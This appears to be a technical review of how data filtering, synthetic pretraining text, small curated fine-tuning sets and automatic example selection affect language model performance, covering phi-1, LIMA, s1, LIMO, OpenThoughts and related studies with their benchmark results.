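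Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering will remain important while compute is the bottleneck. They note that they tested only dense transformers (networks that use every parameter for every token) and did not vary the order or weighting of the data or train the models further after pretraining. Their data came from small random samples of a pre-2023 crawl, so it contained fewer duplicates than the full crawl and little AI-generated text. Large amounts of synthetic training text might postpone the crossing or remove the benefit of poor text. They also could not try every possible filter, so a better one might still beat the unfiltered pool.

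### Irrelevant text and wrong text

A cookie notice changes which pages a model sees but not what follows a question about Python lists, whereas a page that answers the question wrongly does change what follows it. Mohri and colleagues therefore expect large models to tolerate junk like cookie notices but to learn the errors in text that gives wrong answers. They argue that a model will get the capital of France wrong if it reads often enough that the capital is Copenhagen.

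Instead of training models on false statements to test this, they looked for evidence that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for pages sharing keywords with MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones per question. In world religions, they found an average of 5.89 supporting pages and no contradicting ones. Most pages did neither. Four subjects with distinctive vocabulary are a narrow sample, and common misconceptions could be much more frequent elsewhere.

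Their second theoretical model shows when a filter would help against errors. Suppose that a large model answers a question by taking a vote among the training examples, weighted by how similar each one is to the question. Let p be the correct answer's share of the vote before filtering, and let k_wrong and k_right be the shares of wrong and right answers that the filter keeps, weighted in the same way. The filter then lowers the loss on the correct answer by

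`−log( p + (1 − p) · k_wrong/k_right )`

Cookie notices have almost no similarity to the question, so they get almost no weight, and removing them barely changes the loss. If nine in ten relevant pages answer the list question correctly, a filter that keeps 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. If only half are correct, the same filter lowers it by 0.47 nats. A very strict filter can raise the loss by removing nearly all the pages with the right answer. A filter that scores only style may keep confident, well-written wrong answers as often as right ones, in which case the loss on this question does not change.

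## Textbook-style and synthetic pretraining text

Filtering can only select from existing pages, but model builders can also have a language model write the text they want. The best-known early example is phi-1, a small coding model that Microsoft released in June 2023. It was trained on about 7 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of what many competing models used, yet it beat most of them on a standard coding test. At face value, this suggests that quality can replace quantity almost entirely.

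### Building phi-1

As Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), most code on the web is poor teaching material. Files depend on other files, much of the code only sets constants or arranges buttons, and the instructive algorithms sit inside long functions with little documentation. The phi-1 team wanted text that was clear, self-contained and balanced, like a good textbook. They assembled three datasets:

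1. About 6 billion tokens of selected code. The team started with 35 billion tokens of Python files and programming answers. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a small classifier learned to predict the ratings and scored the rest.
2. Just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.
3. About 180 million tokens of exercises, also by GPT-3.5. Each of the 880,000 exercises describes a short Python function and then gives the code.

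A model given the same prompt many times tends to write nearly the same textbook each time, and near-duplicates appear at smaller corpus sizes in generated text than in web text. The team therefore varied each textbook's topic and intended reader, and the function name in each exercise.

Phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, was trained for about eight epochs on the selected code and textbooks, then briefly fine-tuned on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems in which the model writes a Python function that is checked with tests, and 55.5% of MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, scored 33.6% and 52.7%, so phi-1 had a large lead only on HumanEval.

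### What each stage added

Gunasekar and colleagues also trained a version with 350 million parameters, which helps to separate the stages. These are the HumanEval scores:

| Training data | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | – |
| Selected code | 17.7% | – |
| Selected code and textbooks | 20.1% | 29% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

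The model trained on selected code did better after about 75 billion tokens, or some twelve passes over its data, than the one trained on unselected code did after 200 billion. The textbooks added only 2.4 points. The exercises produced by far the largest gain. They made up less than 3% of the data and had the same format as the test.

The next model, phi-1.5, offers a clearer comparison of filtering and generation. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had a language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on 20,000 topics, covering science, daily life and common sense. They also trained a web-only variant on 95 billion tokens of web text and code, selected with phi-1's filtering method. The table adds Falcon-RW, another group's model of the same size, trained on RefinedWeb, the source of most of that web text. The second column shows the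 average score on five common-sense tests. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the most likely continuation of an everyday description.

| Model | Common sense | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW (RefinedWeb) | 51.2% | 25.9% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Web-only variant (filtered) | 52.9% | 30.9% | 47.8% | 17.2% |
| phi-1.5 (almost all synthetic text, plus phi-1's code) | 64.4% | 37.6% | 47.6% | 34.1% |
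| phi-1.5-web (all sources) | 64.2% | 37.9% | 48.4% | 41.4% |

Filtering raised the common-sense average by less than 2 points, and generated text raised it by about 11 more. The estimate for filtering is approximate because different teams trained Falcon-RW and the web-only variant, but most of phi-1.5's advantage clearly came from generated text. That advantage did not extend to HellaSwag, where all four models scored about the same.

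### Overlap with the test

The fine-tuning exercises resemble HumanEval problems, so fine-tuning may have trained phi-1 for that test in particular. For example, one exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line, and its solution is almost the same code as the solution to a HumanEval problem about finding the two closest numbers in a list.

Gunasekar and colleagues first searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both sets and found four matches, all coincidental. However, this kind of search can't detect the exercise about holes. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) shows how much it can miss. Training the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama on reworded HumanEval problems raised its score from 32.9% to 67.7%.

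The phi-1 team's second check compared the meaning and structure of the code. They removed up to 354,000 exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model. The score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a special prompt. The gap is only six problems out of 164 and could be due to chance, though Gunasekar and colleagues call it a large margin.

The breakdown of the results is less favourable to phi-1. Under the strictest definition of similarity, 71 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 81.7% of these, compared with 57.7% for StarCoder. On the other 93 problems, phi-1 solved 26.9% and StarCoder 29.0%. The matched problems are probably easier, since StarCoder also did better on them than on the rest, but they account for all of phi-1's overall lead.

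Models trained on web code have a similar advantage. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found that StarCoder's base version scored 30.5% on HumanEval, but 22.6% without the problems that most closely matched its training data.

The fairest comparison uses 50 new problems written by people who had not seen the exercises, with solutions graded by GPT-4. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, a one-point lead compared with 17 points on HumanEval. Matching a model twelve times its size is still impressive.

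That ability was also narrow. Phi-1 wrote only Python, handled few specialised libraries and did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes. It could write a neural network with three layers but failed when the same request specified four. Gunasekar and colleagues write that none of these limits seems fundamental, though they don't know how much scale it would take to overcome them. Phi-1.5 partly supports this view, since it gained broader skills at the same size.

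### Mixing generated text with web text

Later studies distinguish two ways of generating text. A model can write a textbook from what it learned in training, or it can rephrase an existing web page, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared web text with two kinds of synthetic text, rephrased text and textbooks, by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. The web text was unfiltered Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on Common Crawl, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five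 to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

A finer search found that the best share of encyclopedia-style rephrased text was about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. A mixture with one-third textbooks outperformed plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

These results seem to contradict phi-1.5, which did well after training almost entirely on synthetic text. The choice of test may partly explain the difference. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary English text and left out code and mathematics, where the phi models had made some of their largest gains. They also used a different generator and different prompts from phi-1.5 to produce their textbooks.

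DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports larger benefits from a rephrasing method called BeyondWeb. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 180 billion tokens, 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic. It averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for web text alone and 61.1% for the best rival synthetic dataset. But the 7.1-point gain over web text includes the effect of selection, because BeyondWeb rephrased pages the company had already selected for quality, while the web-only baseline had little filtering.

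The company's smaller experiments control for this better. Each 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, usually 10 billion of selected web text and 10 billion of something else.

| Second 10 billion tokens | Average on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| Ordinary web text | 45.6% |
| More selected web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the selected text | 46.7% |
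| Cosmopedia, a set of generated textbooks and similar texts | 47.1% |
| Rephrased ordinary web text | 48.6% |
| Rephrased selected text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Compared with repeating good web text, doubling the supply of it gained 0.7 points, while rephrasing it gained 3.7. Plain summaries did nearly as well as Cosmopedia, which was generated by a model several times larger. This suggests that much of the benefit of generated textbooks may come from packing more information into each token.

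### Prompts, generators and source pages

In the Hugging Face study *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of the rephrasing process one at a time. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, normally half synthetic and half web text, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the best existing web corpus gave a score of 13.8. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, but turning them into mathematical word problems gave 15.3 and into tables with a question gave 14.8. When the researchers varied the mixture, the best share of synthetic text was 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues had found. Question-like training text probably improves scores on question benchmarks more than it improves loss on ordinary text.

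Larger generators did not help much. With the word-problem prompt, text from a 1-billion-parameter generator led to a score of 15.3, and text from a 27-billion-parameter one led to 14.8. The choice of model family mattered more. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, but SmolLM2 produced the better training data. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's outputs. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with the same word.

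Rephrasing can also make useful training text out of pages that a filter would discard. Replacing half of a high-quality corpus with rephrased low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. *From Data to Device* (2026) found that, in German, a model trained only on rephrased low-rated pages did about as well as models trained on pages with higher original ratings.

Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Its table version scored 17.2 when mixed with good web text, 3.4 points above the best web corpus. But the gains varied by benchmark. In an earlier test, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, by 18.7 points but lowered the HellaSwag score from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that happens to match a benchmark's format for better pretraining data.

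### Many versions of a document

Loss on ordinary web text avoids that problem. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used it to test how far rephrasing can stretch a fixed supply of 200 million tokens when compute is unlimited. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote each document up to 32 times, and a 300-million-parameter model trained on the originals and the rewrites. The smaller model's loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, about what it would reach with 1.48 times as much web text.

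The 32 versions averaged 708 tokens each, for a total of about 3.7 billion generated tokens. They had roughly the same effect as 96 million tokens of new web text. Rephrasing can therefore make up for a shortage of text, but at this scale it took nearly 40 generated tokens to match one token of new web text.

Kim and colleagues got more from the same documents by making "megadocs". Joining all the versions of a document, with the original last, raised the gain to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised the gain to 1.80 times. The best mixtures took about 75% to 90% of their training sequences from a stream of generated text and copies of the originals. Megadocs also let the model train longer before overfitting.

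*Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of organising pretraining text into whole textbooks. The system retrieved passages from a pretraining corpus, grouped them by subject, planned a table of contents and wrote each section from those passages. The books made up 8% of a 200-billion-token mixture for mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on selected data. The researchers did not search for the best share.

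| Book portion of the mixture | Average on 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Whole generated books | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined at random | 54.89 |
| Individually rephrased documents | 54.73 |
| Natural books | 54.81 |

Splitting the books up removed their entire advantage over natural books, even though the text stayed the same. Each model was trained only once, so a 1-point difference is uncertain, but whole books also came first in a smaller comparison with Llama 3 8B.

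*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) instead trains the generator, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model being pretrained. This could produce better text than a fixed prompt, but it also rewards the generator for exploiting any flaw in the three scores.

### What the generator contributes

The 7-billion-token figure for phi-1 does not count the data GPT-3.5 was trained on. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that a student model can outperform its teacher on a narrow task, and phi-1 did score slightly higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5's 47%. They also note that GPT-3.5's text contained many errors. But a model trained on one kind of exercise can outperform a more general model at it even if most of its ability came from that model.

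This objection is weaker for rephrasing, because the source page supplies most of the facts. If the benefit came mainly from the generator's knowledge, stronger generators should produce clearly better data. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion, and in DatologyAI's tests the generator with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best data. Kim and colleagues found that rephrasing helped a larger student more than a smaller one. But none of these experiments trained the generator from scratch on only the student's data, so they can't rule out some transfer of knowledge.

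The phi results therefore support the claim that a small model can learn considerably more from clear, well-organised text than from the same number of tokens of raw web text. Careful selection provides part of that gain. The results do not show that a few billion good tokens can replace a trillion ordinary ones, because a generator trained on far more text wrote much of the material. In the controlled studies, mixing generated text with web text generally gave the best results, which suggests that web text has a variety that generators don't reproduce.

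## Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples

Phi-1's largest gain came at the end of training, from a small set of exercises. Other teams have fine-tuned models on far fewer examples, sometimes only about a thousand. The best-known of these experiments, from 2023, prompted many attempts to find small datasets that match or beat large ones.

### LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 tasks from an existing dataset, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, and they used no reinforcement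 learning.

Human judges then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models.

| Compared with | LIMA's response was better or about as good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the judges preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. A fifth comparison is better evidence about the effect of data, because both models were fine-tuned from the same LLaMA base model. The judges tended to prefer LIMA to the other model, Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that a language model had generated.

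To find out what made the difference, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on various datasets and had ChatGPT rate the responses from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average rating by 0.5 points. Stack Exchange examples also gave better results than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

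The last result is limited because all the extra examples came from one site, so they added more of the same kind of answer. A rating for helpfulness may also not reflect gains in accuracy. LIMA also had gaps that more data might have filled. It was trained on only 13 examples of how to treat harmful requests, and it responded safely to just six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

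Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

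LIMA supports the claim that a few examples can draw out an ability the model already has, but not that they can teach it a new one. The hypothesis implies that they mostly can't. A pretrained model has been trained on plenty of Python answers, but when given the list question it may continue with a second question, as a forum page might. A few hundred examples can train it to answer instead, but they would hardly teach it a programming language that was missing from its pretraining data.

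A small follow-up experiment on conversation is the clearest case of fine-tuning drawing out an ability the model already has. The original 1,000 examples contained no dialogues, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the pretrained model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, even though 30 dialogues are surely too few to teach conversation from nothing.

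However, the hypothesis is hard to refute with small-dataset experiments, because whenever a small dataset works, one can conclude that the ability was already there. Reasoning is a more demanding test than conversational style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews evidence that much of the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version lies in a narrow range of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

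### s1 and LIMO

In early 2025, two teams tried the LIMA approach on mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned it on reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer. Their main test was AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Each yearly set they used had 30 questions.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose their 1,000 examples in four steps:

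1. Collect 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and have a Gemini model from Google write a reasoning trace and an answer for each.
2. For quality, remove failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. The team took 384 of its final examples directly from datasets in this pool that it trusted.
3. For difficulty, remove every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496.
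4. For diversity, pick a subject at random, then a question within it, favouring those with long traces. Repeat until there are 1,000.

They compared the result with other selections from the same pool. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
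| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The selected set did about as well as the full pool, though not better, and needed 7 hours of GPU time instead of 394. The test is too small to show which is better, since the confidence interval for the difference between their scores runs from −13 to +20 points. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the selected set's lead over the random one is four questions.

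The score usually quoted for s1, 56.7%, is higher than the full-pool model's, but only s1 had help during the test. Each time the model was about to end its reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" to its trace, up to four times, which often led it to check its work.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping ones that even strong reasoning models often failed. They then collected solutions from people and several models and chose the ones with the clearest structure and the most checking. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. In a separate test on 500 of the problems, training on the best solutions gave a score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

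They also fine-tuned the same base model on two much larger datasets. It scored 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a project that builds open reasoning data. It scored only 6.5% after training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems, down from 16.5% before any fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to uncurated reasoning chains. But NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary worked answers that probably lack the long stretches of self-checking in LIMO's, so the comparison reflects the style of the solutions as much as their number.

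### The teacher and the length of its answers

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces for the same 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Without forced thinking, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. The 23.3-point gain on AIME 2025 is as large as the selected set's lead on AIME 2024 over the set spread evenly across subjects.

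Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tried a third teacher on the same questions. Training on traces from Claude 3.7 gave 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 87.0% on MATH500, compared with 95.4% on MATH500 for R1's traces. The best problem-solver is not always the best teacher. In their own experiments, the smaller model QwQ-32B produced better training data than R1, although R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on several of the tests.

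Trace length also matters. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples whose traces averaged 11,600 tokens and removed the passages in which the model re-examines its work. This cut the traces to about 330 tokens on average, and the trained model's mean score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Dropping every trace longer than 8,192 tokens instead lowered the score only to 42.3%, but it also left fewer examples.

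Datasets of about a thousand examples can contain very different amounts of text. LIMA's has 750,000 tokens and s1's has 4.7 million. If the 11,600-token average holds across the largest OpenThoughts dataset, its 1.2 million examples contain about 14 billion tokens, twice as much text as phi-1's corpus.

### More examples from the same teacher

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different numbers of R1 solutions to separate quantity from these other differences. The solutions all came from one source and had correct answers. They sorted the 30 questions of AIME 2024 by how well existing models did on them, into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard questions. The fine-tuned model attempted each question at least eight times.

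| Examples | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0% | 64.2% |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% | 71.7% |

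A thousand examples were enough for the medium questions. On the hard ones, accuracy more than doubled between a thousand examples and a million, but the last two rows are public models from the OpenThoughts project. Those models started from the same base model but used a different training recipe and a mixture of mathematics, code and other subjects. Within the controlled runs, the gains stopped at about 10,000 examples, and the dip at 20,000 is a difference of three attempts out of 96. The rise from about 50% to 65% may be due to the extra data or to something else in the OpenThinker2 recipe.

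Sun and colleagues' tests also reverse one of LIMO's results. The public LIMO model scored 53.8% on all 30 questions, about ten points below the model trained on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples. The original s1 scored only 35.8%, and Sun and colleagues suggest that scores from a single run can be inflated.

Careful selection added little when the teacher was the same. The thousand examples in the table, chosen only for length, a correct answer and an even spread of topics, gave 55.7%, and the version of s1 with R1's traces scored 56.3%. Sun and colleagues also tried an unfair selection, a thousand problems chosen for being most similar to the hard test questions. It raised accuracy on those questions by only 5 points, less than doubling the ordinary set did. In the s1 experiment, however, the random thousand did much worse than the selected one, perhaps because it included many easy questions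 with short traces.

The choice of topic made little difference either. Training on a thousand solutions from calculus alone, or number theory alone, gave between 51% and 59% overall. The model evidently learned more about how to work through problems, exploring at length and checking often, than about mathematics.

According to Sun and colleagues, hard questions need more examples because they have many steps, and the chance of getting every step right is roughly the product of the chances at each step. They split one hard geometry problem into four parts, which the s1 model trained on R1's traces solved 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product of these rates is 33%, close to the 37.5% rate at which the model solved the whole problem. In a ten-step problem, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% would raise the overall rate from 35% to 74%.

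On this view, the extra data mostly makes the model more reliable. The model trained on a thousand examples solved 87% of the questions at least once in 32 attempts, while R1 solved 90% at least once in only eight attempts. But the extremely hard questions need an unusual approach, and no amount of fine-tuning data in these tests made any real difference to them.

### Scaling to a million examples

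Guha and colleagues provide better evidence on large datasets because they applied one recipe at many dataset sizes. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose the recipe. The table combines results from several of these experiments. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
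| None | 15.0% | 70.8% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 64.5% |

MATH500 scores had almost levelled off by 100,000 examples, but scores on the other two tests were still rising. The amount of data that seems to be enough depends on how hard the test is, as with Sun and colleagues' medium and hard questions.

The recipe samples 16 answers to each question, so its 1.2 million examples would contain about 75,000 questions. In smaller experiments with the total held at 31,600 examples, using fewer questions with 16 answers each worked about as well as using more questions with one answer each. Taking all the questions from the best one or two sources also worked better than mixing 16 sources.

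In practice, teams that can collect more data also fine-tune general assistants on far more than a thousand examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, put the instruction-tuning sets behind well-known models at 300,000 to several million examples. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used 2.3 million.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

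Dohmatob and colleagues, whose theory predicts when hard examples are the best ones to keep, apply it to this disagreement. They see a paradox in two sets of AIME results. On average over all the questions, less data seems to be better:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | LIMO team |
| 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | LIMO team |
| All 59,000 in s1's pool | 53.3% | s1 team |
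| 1,000 selected from that pool | 56.7% | s1 team, with forced extra thinking |

On the hard questions alone, Sun and colleagues found that more data is better. According to Dohmatob and colleagues, the base model is a strong generator for most AIME questions, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but it is a weak generator for the hardest questions and needs a broad dataset to build basic skills. (They give the figure for a million examples as 64.9%, while the original table has 64.6%.)

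There may be no paradox to explain, though the idea is reasonable. The first table combines results from two teams, and the s1 team measured the same model at 26.7% before fine-tuning. Without forced thinking, the model trained on the selected thousand examples scored 50.0%, slightly below the one trained on the full pool. Sun and colleagues' average score over all 30 questions also rose with more data, from 55.7% to 66.7% at 10,000 examples. It rose less than the score on hard questions because scores on the easy and medium questions, nearly half the test, were already close to 100%.

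The theory also fits the experiments only loosely. Its generator is whatever labels the training data. In s1 the labels came from Gemini, and in LIMO they came mostly from R1, other models and human experts. Dohmatob and colleagues instead treat the base model as the generator, although it was the student in these experiments.

### When a thousand examples are enough

Success with so few examples depends heavily on the base model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same architecture and size but weaker pretraining data in mathematics and code, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. A weaker model may improve a lot with more data. Training on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 4.7% to 37.0% on the same test, though the Qwen model of similar size reached 54.3%.

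The model must also be nearly able to perform the skill before fine-tuning, as it was with LIMA's dialogues and the medium AIME questions. RL on a small set of tasks has a similar requirement, because the model must sometimes succeed to receive any reward.

The evidence is mixed on whether the examples must also be correct. The s1 team's grader marked only 53.6% of its thousand answers as right, and 63.0% in the version with R1's traces. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping everything. On an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, checking the answers lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.1% to 64.5%.

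These wrong answers were a strong model's failed attempts at difficult problems. Much of their reasoning was probably sound, and they didn't all make the same mistake, unlike a thousand examples that all answer the list question with a set. In LIMA, the model had to imitate the response itself, and the filtered examples gave clearly better results.

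## Scored selection and random sampling in instruction tuning

Assembling a set like LIMA's takes a lot of human work, so researchers have looked for ways to pick good fine-tuning examples automatically. Most methods score each example in a large pool and keep the highest-scoring ones. The fairer test of a score is to compare the selected examples with the same number drawn at random. Training on a random subset sometimes produces a better model than training on the whole pool, so beating the whole pool doesn't by itself show that a score works.

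### Scoring examples one at a time

The simplest approach is to ask a stronger model to rate each example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 responses in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 rated at least 4.5. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on these examples beat one fine-tuned on a random set of the same size on all four benchmarks. Some of the margins were tiny, such as one problem on HumanEval (12.20% against 11.59%). On MMLU, the model trained on the selected set scored 38.8% and the one trained on the random set 36.9%, but training on all of Alpaca gave 40.9%.

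Other methods need no stronger model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of a question Q and answer A as

`IFD(Q, A) = s(A | Q) / s(A)`

where s(A | Q) is the model's average loss per token on the answer when it also sees the question, and s(A) is its loss on the answer alone. If an answer to the Python list question has a loss of 2 nats per token alone and 1 nat with the question, its IFD is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the question barely helps the model predict the answer, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of a difficult instruction. They discard examples above 1, where the question and answer probably don't match, and keep the highest of the rest. People preferred the model trained on 5% of Alpaca to the one trained on all of it in 49 of 100 comparisons and preferred the other in 26. Its MMLU score,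 however, was 36.5% instead of 41.7%.

A vague answer that would suit almost any question can also have a high IFD score. *T-SHIRT* (2025) found that more than 20% of response tokens in existing datasets are uninformative, and that leaving them out changes the scores considerably.

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, try to predict the loss that a model would reach after training on a dataset. They fine-tuned 129 models on different mixtures of 1,000 examples, measured each model's loss on a test set, and fitted a formula to the results:

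`log L ∝ 0.0274 − 0.0078·Rew + 0.4421·Und − 0.3212·Nat − 0.1520·Coh`

Rew is a score from a reward model, and the other three are another model's ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the responses are. Oddly, more understandable responses raise the predicted loss, perhaps because the ratings overlap. Cao and colleagues applied the formula to 100,000 examples from the OpenOrca dataset. Training on the 1,000 examples with the lowest predicted loss gave a loss of 0.958, compared with 1.001 for a random 1,000. With 20,000 examples, both methods gave 0.991. On a second test set, selection still gave a lower loss with 20,000 examples, but the gap was 0.021, down from 0.035 with 1,000.

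### Scoring examples against other examples

If a method rates each example separately, its top thousand may all be alike. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, describe two methods that aim for diversity instead. DiverseEvol places the examples in embedding space and repeatedly adds

`argmaxᵢ minⱼ distance(xᵢ, pⱼ)`

where the xᵢ are the candidates and the pⱼ are the examples it has already chosen. In other words, it adds the candidate whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away. If the chosen examples were at 0 and 10 on a line and the candidates at 1, 4 and 9, it would add the one at 4. ZIP uses file compression instead of embeddings. It looks for a set that compresses poorly, because repetition makes text easier to compress.

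The remaining methods choose data for a particular purpose, described by a few sample questions and answers. *LESS* (2024) estimates how much training on a candidate x would lower the loss on a target set V. Its score is

`Inf(x, V) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos( ∇ℓ(V; θᵢ), Γ(x; θᵢ) )`

Each θᵢ is a saved version of the model from a short training run, and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that point. ∇ℓ(V; θᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on the target set, and Γ(x; θᵢ) is the update that the training algorithm would make from x. A high cosine means that the update for x would also reduce the loss on the target set. *LESS* reports that computing the gradients takes 48 hours on one GPU, while the selection itself takes less than a minute.

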